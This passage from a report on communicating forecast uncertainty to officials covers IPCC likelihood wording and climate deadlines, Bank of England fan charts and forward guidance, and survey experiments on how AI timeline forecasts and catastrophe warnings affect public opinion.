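Budescu and colleagues worried that readers who take the IPCC's likelihood phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended will underestimate how serious climate change is. Other critics think the IPCC already understates it, since people who must agree on a text tend to settle on what nobody disputes. In 2007, Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues urged the IPCC to say more about structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the models are right.

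Their case rested largely on sea level. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. It left out any future speedup in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because its authors could not estimate it. A reader who missed that caveat would have taken 59 centimeters for the worst case. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues, one of them Oppenheimer, argued that climate scientists tend to favor less dramatic conclusions, partly for fear of seeming alarmist.

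The IPCC's defenders can point to cases where it overstated climate change. Its first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, but the world has warmed by a little over 0.2°C per decade. The 2007 report also claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the IPCC admitted in 2010 was poorly substantiated. The charge that the IPCC understates danger is most convincing for processes like the collapse of ice sheets, where scientists have no good estimate and may leave the danger out of the headline range.

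Mastrandrea and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, warning that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion. They also ask for information about unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, which a "likely" range doesn't provide because up to a third of the probability can lie outside it.

The IPCC's 2021 report went further, using "low-likelihood, high-impact" storylines, which describe how a chain of physical events could unfold, often without a precise probability. For very high emissions, the report gave a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100, and added that a rise approaching 2 meters could not be ruled out. A city planning a flood wall can use the likely range to set the wall's height and the 2-meter figure to decide whether the wall should be easy to raise.

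Newspapers reported Britain's reasonable worst-case scenarios as failed forecasts, and storylines carry the same risk. The IPCC's wording may add to that risk. *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025) describes a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents. Some of the IPCC's words made respondents think that scientists were "divided" and the predictions "extreme or implausible."

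Officials working on AI still have a strong reason to want summaries to include extreme outcomes. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave four AI results an average probability of 9.7 percent, which the IPCC would call "very unlikely." All four occurred, though a summary limited to likely outcomes would have omitted them.

### How "2030 to 2052" became "12 years"

In October 2018 the IPCC concluded that global warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. The Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN." *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the 12 years to 2030, the early end of that range. The headline left out the rest of the range and the condition about the current rate, and it presented a temperature threshold as a catastrophe.

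The date had some basis in the same IPCC report, which found that keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030. This makes 2030 a reasonable target date for policy, but it doesn't mean disaster will strike then.

Asayama and colleagues see the deadline as the last in a series of translations. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. They later expressed the danger as a temperature, scientists converted the temperature into a carbon budget (the carbon dioxide that people can still emit), and others converted the budget into time. Two research institutions put countdown clocks on their websites. Time appeals to people because they have a better feel for years than for billions of tonnes of gas. But a length of time can easily turn into a deadline, and briefers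 who use it need to guard against that.

The deadline seems to have energized people. Asayama and colleagues credit the headlines with sparking the school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests, the Green New Deal proposal in the United States and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. That overstates the headlines' role, because Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the report, though the headlines may still have helped the movement spread.

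Asayama and colleagues object to deadlines for several reasons. If the date passes without a visible disaster, people may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm. Politicians may try to extend the deadline, for example by letting temperatures overshoot for a while or by cooling the planet artificially while emissions continue. The message may also reach only people who are already worried and alienate the rest. Mike Hulme, who co-wrote the article, later told Grist that the 1.5°C goal was itself dangerous because it had always been nearly impossible to achieve.

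Asayama and colleagues argued these points but did not measure trust before and after a deadline. The closest evidence comes from studies of tornado and hurricane warnings, which have had conflicting results on whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning.

An earlier climate deadline shows why the effect is hard to measure. In June 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate." They warned that if emissions kept rising or even stayed level beyond 2020, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable." Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) marked the day the three years ran out. Emissions fell during the pandemic and later rose to new records. The warning may well have been correct, but nothing visible to the public happened in June 2020.

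The predicted date of an event is easier to check than the date of a last chance to act. If a forecaster says AI will automate most office work by 2028, everyone can check in 2029. The AI 2027 scenario, despite the year in its title, also mostly describes events, so readers can compare it with what happens. If a campaigner says 2028 is the last year in which governments can still control AI, there may be nothing to check, and the campaigner will be tempted to announce another last year. Forecasters who give a last chance can reduce these problems by stating the condition behind the date and saying in advance what they will conclude if the date passes.

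### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to give AI policy a shared scientific basis, much as the IPCC does for climate policy. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel.

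Like the IPCC, Bengio and colleagues recommend no specific policies. But governments do not approve their text line by line. The advisory panel comments on drafts, and the writers decide what to change. This saves time and prevents governments from watering down the findings, but it also leaves governments free to ignore them. The United States commented on earlier versions and then, according to Bengio, declined to sign the final one.

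Bengio and colleagues also did not adopt the IPCC's likelihood scale. On the pace of progress up to 2030, they write that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely." In the IPCC's terms, this is low agreement, and it describes the field honestly. Computer Weekly also quotes them as writing that progress could "plateau near current capability levels, slow, remain steady, or accelerate dramatically." Every outcome is consistent with that sentence, so officials can't use it to decide which one to prepare for first.

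They do better when they give conditions and numbers. They write that if the seven-month doubling time holds, AI will complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. They also report that experts forecast a 50 percent chance that AI would score 55 percent on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030. They list what officials should watch to tell the trajectories apart, including tests on real-world tasks and the rate of new algorithmic ideas.

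Some of these numbers were soon out of date. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, when leading models completed 30-minute software tasks with 80 percent success. At one doubling every seven months, they would have needed about 18 months to reach the same success rate on tasks of three hours and six minutes. A model did so on May 8, 2026, three months after the edition was published. Todd reports that models were scoring 94 percent on FrontierMath by September, though that figure may cover a different mix of problems.

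The IPCC's schedule would be far too slow for AI. The IPCC publishes a full assessment every six or seven years, and in six years a quantity that doubles every seven months grows more than a thousandfold. Even an annual report falls behind when time horizons grow tenfold in a year, as they have recently. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl admit in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year is too few. They published two shorter updates between the first and second editions, the later one on November 25, 2025 (Australia's Department of Industry, *Second key update*, 2025).

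More frequent updates shorten the delay, but officials still have to make decisions with incomplete evidence. The United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, warned in its preliminary report in July 2026 that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to be useful, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). An assessment could stay useful for longer if it included the formula along with the current value. An official who has a starting length, a range of doubling times and the date of the last measurement can update the estimate without waiting for the next edition.

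The *International AI Safety Report* has had officials' attention. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second edition, and India planned to showcase it at its AI summit that month. It is much harder to identify a government decision made because of the report. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, provides most of its secretariat, so British officials may learn from it in ways that leave no public trace. The report also recommends no policies, so researchers can't count how many governments adopted its advice, as they could with the tax reminder letters in Brazil.

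The influence of the IPCC's 2018 report is easier to trace. A week after its publication, the British government asked the Climate Change Committee whether the country should set a tougher emissions target. The committee recommended net-zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament wrote that target into law in June 2019. By then the "12 years" protests had begun, so the law can't be credited to the science alone. But the request came before most of the protests, and it went to a permanent body whose job was to turn the IPCC's findings into a target that Parliament could vote on.

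## Central bank fan charts, guidance and scenarios

Changes in interest rates take a year or more to affect prices, so the Bank of England has to set rates for the inflation it expects by then. An official drafting an AI law has a similar problem, because the law will apply to systems that don't exist yet. The Bank has published probabilities around its inflation forecasts since the 1990s. It has also made promises about future interest rates, one of which expired more than two years earlier than the Bank expected.

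### How a fan chart works

A fan chart shows past inflation as a line, which widens into colored bands where the forecast begins. In its *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026), the Bank of England expects inflation to land in the darkest central band on 30 out of 100 occasions. Each of the two pairs of lighter bands around it adds another 30, so the whole fan covers 90 and inflation should fall outside it on the other 10. The Bank bases the fan's width on its forecast errors since 2004, excluding those from the pandemic.

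Until recently, the fan could also lean to one side. The Bank drew it from a two-piece normal distribution, which joins half of one bell curve to half of another with a different spread. Wallis (2014), in *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution*, traces the idea to a book by Gustav Fechner from 1897. The density is

f(x) = A × exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ1²)) for x below μ

f(x) = A × exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ2²)) for x above μ

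with A = √(2/π) / (σ1 + σ2), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here μ is the most likely value (the mode), and σ1 and σ2 are the spreads below and above it. The chance of a result below μ is σ1 / (σ1 + σ2), and the mean is μ + √(2/π) × (σ2 − σ1), or roughly μ plus 0.8 times the difference between the spreads.

Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2 percent. The table compares a symmetric forecast with one that leans upward.

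| | No skew (σ1 = 1, σ2 = 1) | Upward skew (σ1 = 1, σ2 = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely inflation rate | 2% | 2% |
| Mean | 2% | 2.4% |
| Chance of inflation above 2% | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of inflation above 4% | 2.3% | 11% |
| Chance of inflation below 0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The Bank reported skew as the gap between the mean and the mode, according to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020). In the example the gap is only 0.4 points, but inflation above 4 percent is almost five times as likely as it would be without skew.

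AI timelines can be much more skewed, since a capability may arrive a few years early or several decades late. If the most likely year is 2030, with a spread of 1.5 years before it and 6 years after it, the capability has only a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and the median is about 2033. An official who hears "most likely in 2030" could easily think it has a 50 percent chance of arriving by then.

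Fan charts can be scored against what later happened. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) tested 45 of the Bank's forecasts from 1993 to 2004 and another 45 from 2004 to 2015. The earlier set seemed well calibrated, but the later set failed the test over part of the range. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the fan charts for inflation were relatively well calibrated and those for economic growth less so.

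### The case against the fan chart

British inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in October 2022, far above the Bank of England's forecast from a year earlier. In July 2023 the Bank commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The Bank published the review in April 2024 and committed to acting on all 12 recommendations (Bank of England, 2024).

Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England eliminate its fan charts. *The Bernanke Review*, by Aikman and Barwell, reprints his objections that the charts have "weak conceptual foundations," add little that the Bank couldn't convey more directly, and get little attention from the public. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios beside its central forecast and to put less emphasis on that forecast. The central forecast assumes the interest rates that financial markets expect, even when the Bank's Monetary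 Policy Committee thinks they are wrong.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks, identifies a different weakness in fan charts in *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026). Its example is 2020, when the economy's path depended on whether a Covid vaccine would arrive soon. A fan centered on the average of the two possible paths can be darkest where nobody expects the economy to go. AI forecasts have the same problem if progress will either stall or continue at its recent pace. A fan that averages the two would highlight moderate progress, which may be the least likely outcome.

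Many economists who follow the Bank were unhappy to lose the charts. Charles Goodhart, one of the contributors to Aikman and Barwell's collection, thought the choice of scenarios would be "even more ad hoc than the fan chart," because there are so many to choose from. David Aikman asked how anyone could hold the committee to account for its scenarios. With a fan chart, one can check over many years how often inflation fell inside each band. Another economist, unnamed in the collection, argued that the format hadn't caused the inflation of 2022, because the Bank had misjudged the economy and would have made the same decisions with any chart.

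The last objection is a persuasive explanation of what happened in 2022, but it doesn't settle which format is better. A good format can show officials how much depends on an uncertain number, even though it can't correct a bad forecast.

The Bank committed to all 12 recommendations but was still publishing fan charts in July 2026. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the charts would stay "for now," without skew, and that the committee would describe the balance of risks in words instead. This seems a step backward, since readers interpret such words less consistently than numbers. But Bauer, Berge and colleagues (2025) report that major central banks communicate uncertainty mainly in words.

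Other central banks have kept their fan charts too. The BIS found that almost 75 percent of the 25 central banks it studied published them in 2025, only slightly fewer than in 2019. About 45 percent published scenarios with numbers, up from roughly 25 percent before the pandemic.

### Scenarios in 2026

In February 2026 the Bank of England expected inflation to fall to 2.0 percent by the third quarter. Then war in the Middle East disrupted oil and gas supplies, and by the end of April the Bank expected 3.3 percent for the same quarter. The Bank's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios and made none of them the central projection. They differed mainly in how high energy prices would go and how much wages and other prices would rise in response. In July the Bank returned to a central projection, accompanied by a milder scenario and an adverse one.

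| Report | Projection or scenario | Peak inflation | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Scenario A | 3.6% | End of 2026 |
| April | Scenario B | 3.7% | End of 2026 |
| April | Scenario C | 6.2% | Early 2027 |
| July | Milder scenario | 3.0% | Late 2026 |
| July | Central projection | 3.2% | Late 2026 |
| July | Adverse scenario | 4.5% | Spring 2027 |
| November | Expected path | About 5% | Mid-2027 |

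The last row comes from the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), when the committee raised its interest rate, Bank Rate, from 3.75 to 4 percent. In just over three months, the expected peak had risen above the peak in July's adverse scenario. Energy prices had risen materially, and the Bank had warned in July that worse outcomes were possible, though less likely. But anyone who treated the two July scenarios as the limits of possible outcomes would have been unprepared. Scenario C would have covered the new path, but the Bank had left it out in July. People who write AI scenarios may face the same temptation to drop the extreme case after a few quiet months.

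In April the Bank used simple rules to estimate the interest rates each scenario would require, and found that Scenario C would require materially higher rates than markets expected. Each committee member also explained in the minutes how they were taking the scenarios into account. Both steps would help with the confusion between scenarios and forecasts that troubled British ministers in 2020. An AI ministry could likewise write down what it would do in each scenario, so that officials could use a scenario without having to believe it will happen.

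Bank staff have also started to address Goodhart's objection. They chose the July scenarios partly by comparing their spread with a reference distribution of possible outcomes. This makes it harder to publish three scenarios that are nearly the same, though it doesn't give any of them a probability.

### Experiments on showing uncertainty

Central banks worry that admitting uncertainty will weaken their influence, and one laboratory experiment suggests that it can. Rholes and Petersen (2021), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, had participants repeatedly predict inflation one and two periods ahead in a simulated economy, where their combined predictions affected actual inflation. Some participants saw the central bank's projection as a single number, and others also saw the range of likely outcomes around it.

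The single number reduced disagreement among participants, made them less uncertain and moved their predictions closer to rational ones. Adding the range weakened many of these benefits and made the bank's projections less credible.

This is not a reason for AI forecasters to hide their ranges. Inflation depends partly on what people expect, in the simulated economy as in a real one, so when people agree on a single number, their agreement helps make it true. But officials' agreement on a date won't make AI systems improve on that schedule.

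Experiments outside central banking found a smaller loss of trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. They presented facts such as unemployment figures with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. These facts were about the present, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future.

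The economist Michael McMahon describes the choice as "influence today vs influence tomorrow" in *Uncertainty Comms* (2025). A confident number may persuade more people now but lose the forecaster more trust if it proves wrong. An experiment that ends within hours will measure the persuasion better than the loss of trust.

### Guidance that sounded like a promise

Forward guidance is what a central bank says about its future interest rates. BIS distinguishes *Delphic* guidance, which forecasts what the bank will probably do, from *Odyssean* guidance, which commits the bank to a course, often for as long as stated conditions hold. The public often misses the difference. According to BIS, people tend to hear an unconditional commitment even when the bank has explicitly tied its guidance to the economy.

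In August 2013 the Bank of England's new governor, Mark Carney, announced that the Bank would not raise Bank Rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent. Unemployment was then 7.8 percent, and the Bank expected the fall to take about three years. It stressed that reaching 7 percent would prompt a discussion, not an automatic increase, and reserved the right to act sooner if inflation or financial stability required it.

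Official figures published in April 2014 showed unemployment at 6.9 percent, only eight months after the announcement. The Bank had already replaced the threshold in February with vaguer guidance about spare capacity in the economy. It did not raise rates until November 2017.

Strictly speaking, the Bank kept its promise, because it didn't raise rates before unemployment reached 7 percent. But it had published the threshold together with a forecast, and people could easily combine the two into "no increase until 2016." When the forecast turned out to be wrong, the guidance seemed to have failed too. In June 2014 Carney hinted at an earlier increase than markets expected, then sounded more cautious, and the MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend." It is hard to say how much of the damage came from the threshold and how much from these later mixed signals.

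The 7 percent threshold also proved a poorer guide to when inflation would rise than the Bank had expected, because unemployment fell quickly while wages and productivity stayed weak.

In 2021 Australia's central bank said that it would not raise rates until inflation was sustainably within its target range, which it did not expect before 2024 at the earliest. Many borrowers remembered only the year, not the condition. The bank raised rates in May 2022, and its governor, Philip Lowe, later apologized to people who had taken out mortgages because of what it had said. Adrian Pagan, another contributor to Aikman and Barwell's collection, concludes that a likely path for rates soon "starts being treated as what will happen."

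Central banks have largely given up this kind of guidance. More than 55 percent of those in the BIS sample gave it in the 2010s, but only 20 percent did in 2025.

### The Federal Reserve's dots

In January 2012, the Federal Reserve began publishing a chart of anonymous dots, each marking the interest rate that one policymaker thinks will be appropriate at the end of a given year. The chart shows disagreement that a consensus would hide, much like the chart of 30 climate models that worked best with officials in Paris.

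The dots have been poor forecasts in unusual times. In December 2021 the median dot for the end of 2022 was 0.9 percent. Inflation surged, and the policy rate ended 2022 at about 4.4 percent. Each dot depends on a policymaker's view of the economy, but the chart doesn't show which inflation forecast belongs to which dot, so a reader can't tell whether two policymakers disagree about where inflation is going or about how to respond to it. A chart of AI timelines would have the same fault if it showed each expert's date without the assumptions behind it.

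Publishing interest rate projections can increase disagreement among private forecasters, according to *How Do Central Bank Projections and Forward Guidance Influence Private-Sector Forecasts?*. Possible reasons include a poor record of past projections and the difficulty of interpreting them when the economy is unusually uncertain.

### How AI forecasting differs

Central banks forecast the same few quantities every quarter. The Bank of England can base its fan charts on two decades of its own forecast errors, and its staff publicly assess past forecasts in the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate by common benchmarks, despite large recent errors. METR's time-horizon chart is less than two years old, and the tasks behind it have already changed. A fan chart based on such a short record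 would look more reliable than it is.

A central bank also learns quickly when it is wrong and can respond soon after. The February 2026 forecast was out of date by April, and the committee could reconsider interest rates at its next meeting. A legislature that misjudges AI growth may need years to amend the law.

The most important difference is that a central bank can change what it forecasts by setting interest rates. Its inflation projections usually return to about 2 percent, partly because everyone expects the bank to act if they don't. In one BIS simulation, a surge in demand raises inflation by 2 percentage points if interest rates stay unchanged, and by half as much if the bank responds. An official who sees only the second projection may wonder why the bank needs to do anything, so BIS suggests showing the scenario both with and without the response. Forecasts of harm from AI should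 also be shown both ways, because a forecast that assumes governments will act in time can make action seem unnecessary.

### Thresholds in place of dates

Despite its poor reputation, the 2013 guidance had an advantage over a fixed date. Unemployment fell faster than expected and reached the threshold two years early, and nobody had to revise the threshold. A promise to keep rates unchanged until 2016 would have committed the Bank to a date based on its mistaken forecast.

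Suppose AI can handle two-hour tasks today, and a law will require outside testing of advanced AI models starting either in 24 months or when AI can handle 32-hour tasks.

| Doubling time | Task length when the fixed date arrives | Time until the 32-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 22 hours | 28 months |
| 3.6 months | 203 hours | 14 months |

If a requirement takes effect when AI can do a certain thing, rather than on a fixed date, legislators don't have to decide which doubling time to believe. They only have to agree on what should happen at that threshold. A legislator who expects progress to stall can readily vote for the requirement, believing it will never apply. Thresholds are therefore most useful with officials who distrust forecasts, and less useful with those who believe the forecast but oppose the policy.

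Even with a threshold, governments need to forecast, because they take time to prepare. If the testing agency needs a year to hire staff, it has to start when AI can handle tasks of about 10 hours if progress follows the slower pace, or 3 hours if it follows the faster one. At the faster pace, it would have to start within about ten weeks. The law could set a second, lower threshold for releasing the money for hiring.

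The measure also has to remain a good guide to what it is meant to track. Unemployment stopped being a good guide to inflation within months, and AI's time horizon could rise without much change in what AI does at work. METR's older tasks were unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours, so they could not have shown when AI reached 32 hours. A threshold that combines several measures is safer than one based on a single benchmark.

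The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is easier to measure. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. But computing power is an input, and developers may learn to build equally capable models with less. Since 2023, AI companies have also promised to add safeguards when their models reach stated capabilities. They usually run the tests themselves and can rewrite the thresholds, whereas Britain's unemployment figures came from a statistics office that the Bank did not control.

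Lawmakers can avoid the Bank's worst difficulty by deciding in advance what happens if a threshold is reached early. The Bank had promised only to reconsider its policy when unemployment reached 7 percent, so the public had to guess what it would do at that point. An AI law could make the testing requirement take effect automatically and let the legislature vote to suspend it, so that officials who wanted to wait would have to say so in public.

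## Survey experiments on AI timelines and warnings

In 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date in an AI forecast affects voters' demand for help. They found that it made almost no difference, although a voter who hears that AI could replace most office workers in two years has more reason to demand help than one who hears 36 years. By contrast, when central banks gave the public a date, many people remembered it and forgot the conditions attached.

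### Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. One randomly chosen group read that experts expected "transformative AI" in 2026, another in 2030 and a third in 2060. All three read that it could replace people in jobs such as software engineer, legal clerk, teacher and nurse. A control group got no date. Participants then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about job loss. They also rated policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

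*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies in the survey. Taken together, the survey's three forecasts did make people more concerned about technological unemployment, but no more supportive of the policies. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who read about AI's rapid development expected automation slightly sooner.

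Press accounts disagree about which date worried people. The UC Merced article first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one. The abstract contradicts the claim about shorter timelines and mentions neither claim about 2060. Even if only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect, it may not have worried people more than the 2026 forecast did, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance. The safest reading is that any forecast raised concern a little and the year made no clear difference.

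The experiment could also have missed modest effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives less than an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference smaller than 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. So a near date probably doesn't change support for retraining by a large amount, but it could change it by 3 or 4 points.

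### Why the date mattered so little

In the earlier formula, k is how far people move from their own estimate toward the evidence, as a fraction of the gap between the two. The 2026 and 2060 groups read forecasts 34 years apart. If both groups had started with similar beliefs and moved halfway toward the forecast they read, their estimates would have ended up 17 years apart on average. The forecasts barely changed people's expectations, so k must have been small.

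People may have doubted the forecast. Menon and Zhang suggest that a takeover of jobs by 2026 seemed less credible than one by 2060. Alternatively, people may already have been sure of their own views, since Menon and Zhang also call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn." The data can't separate these explanations, because a confident person who reads a trustworthy forecast can have the same k as an unsure person who reads a dubious one. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the experts, and they asked about confidence only after people had read the forecast, which could have changed their confidence. A follow-up could ask about confidence first and vary who makes the forecast.

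Doubting the 2026 date was reasonable. By October 2026, AI had not had large effects on employment, so anyone who ignored that forecast when planning a career would have lost little.

Menon and Zhang designed the experiment around construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. If a near date alone made a threat feel near, worry should have been highest in the 2026 group and lowest in the 2060 group. The results count against that simple version of the theory. But mentioning a year in a short text may not make the threat feel any closer, and then the experiment didn't really test the theory.

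There may also be a more basic problem with dates. GovAI's *Trend across time*, the automation chapter of an earlier report by Zhang and Allan Dafoe, found that Americans did not expect labor market disruption to increase with time. Someone who doesn't expect 2060 to be more disruptive than 2030 has little use for the date in a forecast.

An average effect near zero can also hide large effects that cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects on work. The information reduced their concerns, but it shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed beforehand. A forecast of rapid AI progress might similarly lead some people to want more retraining and others to consider it pointless.

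None of these explanations fully accounts for why concern rose but policy support did not. That looks more like a failure at the last step, where people believe a warning but don't want action. Respondents may have already supported the policies, or doubted that a government program would save their jobs. Motivated reasoning is also possible, since participants in Meikle and Bonner's experiments rejected the implications of growth they had predicted themselves.

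### Earlier experiments on automation

Zhang had seen similar results before ChatGPT existed. In three experiments made public in 2019, Zhang told people how many jobs automation might eliminate. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people opposed trade and immigration as much as before, even after seeing evidence that automation threatened jobs far more. They also became no more supportive of retraining. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) summarizes the finding as "The threat of automation does not change policy preferences."

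Zhang concluded that economic anxiety might not be the main reason for right-wing populism, and that people may feel threatened by outsiders instead. If so, correcting people's beliefs about what threatens their jobs won't change their views on trade. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, lists other experiments in which reminders of automation had little effect on policy views.

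Massimo Anelli and colleagues found a larger effect when they had workers watch videos of an AI model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos changed workers' support for restricting the technology, for example through an automation tax or AI regulation, but not their support for ordinary redistribution. They differed from Menon and Zhang's forecasts in at least two ways, because they concerned the viewer's own job and showed what AI could already do. We can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered more.

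### Political messages in three countries

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, a sample large enough to detect small effects. The study received funding from the Italian province of Bolzano. In the control group, only 24 percent knew that language models work by prediction, while others thought they follow fixed rules or copy the human brain. But 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene.

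Everyone outside the control group read a made-up political statement about automation and AI. The optimistic version promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points.

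| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Menon and Zhang's smaller sample could easily have missed most of these effects, though probably not the 12.1-point rise. The studies also measured different outcomes, and agreeing that politicians should do something is easier than supporting a basic income. Participants may have mentioned job losses more often in their written reasons partly because they had just read a statement about job losses.

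When people chose specific policies, the message mattered less. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts, so reading about the subject at all may have been enough to raise support. The clearest exception was a tax on robots, which people who read the pessimistic statement supported more than those who read the optimistic one.

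To measure something closer to political action, Battiston and colleagues also offered participants three Change.org petitions, one for each outlook. Almost 43 percent of the whole sample said they intended to sign one, but only about 3 percent did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. More than half of the actual signatures went to the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues calculate that this would amount to 6.8 million signatures across the whole US population, but that assumes everyone gets a link to the petition at the end of a survey.

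Their title states that politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization. They report a drop of about 3 percentage points in willingness to sign a petition after the statements that were not pessimistic. A reassuring message may simply have made a petition seem less necessary. They also found that people who started out positive about AI responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those who started out negative responded more to the optimistic one, so opinions moved closer together. The researchers think this helps explain why parties, which look for issues that divide voters, have said little about AI. If so, a politician can believe a forecast, know that most voters want something done, and still see no electoral advantage in raising the subject.

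### Making a distant risk feel close

Giving people a date may do little to reduce psychological distance. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) tried a stronger method. Participants answered questions about their circumstances, and an AI system used the answers to begin a story about how a policy failure would affect their lives. They then spent about six minutes continuing the story, with the system suggesting the next few words whenever they paused.

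The experiments covered science funding (1,007 participants) and attacks on satellites (894), not AI. In the first, people wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily life. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same topic, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

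The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.5 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile.

| Outcome | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: risk feels close | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy support | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
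| Satellites: risk feels close | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: policy support | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but policy support rose substantially only for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarizing. They also measured support with two questions in the first experiment and seven in the second, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

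In the science experiment, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story among people who knew little about science funding, but had almost no effect among the rest. This fits the evidence from Danish politicians that information has less effect once people have a position to defend. A similar story about AI might work best on people who have not thought much about AI.

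However, the method can make a risk feel close whether or not it is likely. Someone who imagines an attack on satellites for six minutes learns nothing about its probability. An official who then spends too much on preventing it has overweighted the risk. Anyone using such stories to explain AI timelines would need to give the probability as well.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from existing harms such as discrimination and disinformation, as critics of such warnings often argue. In experiments published in April 2025, they showed more than 10,000 participants different accounts of AI, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Reading about future catastrophes made participants more concerned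 about them but no less alert to present harms, which worried them more throughout.

This is good evidence that individuals don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, where a committee that spends a month on catastrophic risk has one less month to work on discrimination.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has failed to produce sustained mobilization, and they recommend talking about concrete harms instead. They blame exponential growth bias, people's reluctance to think about death, and the lack of any link to the listener's own life. The last reason fits the results with personal stories. But several members of the team work for organizations that try to influence public debate on AI. A lack of mobilization also doesn't show that the message was at fault, because the petition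 results showed that most people who say they will act on AI don't, regardless of what they have just read.

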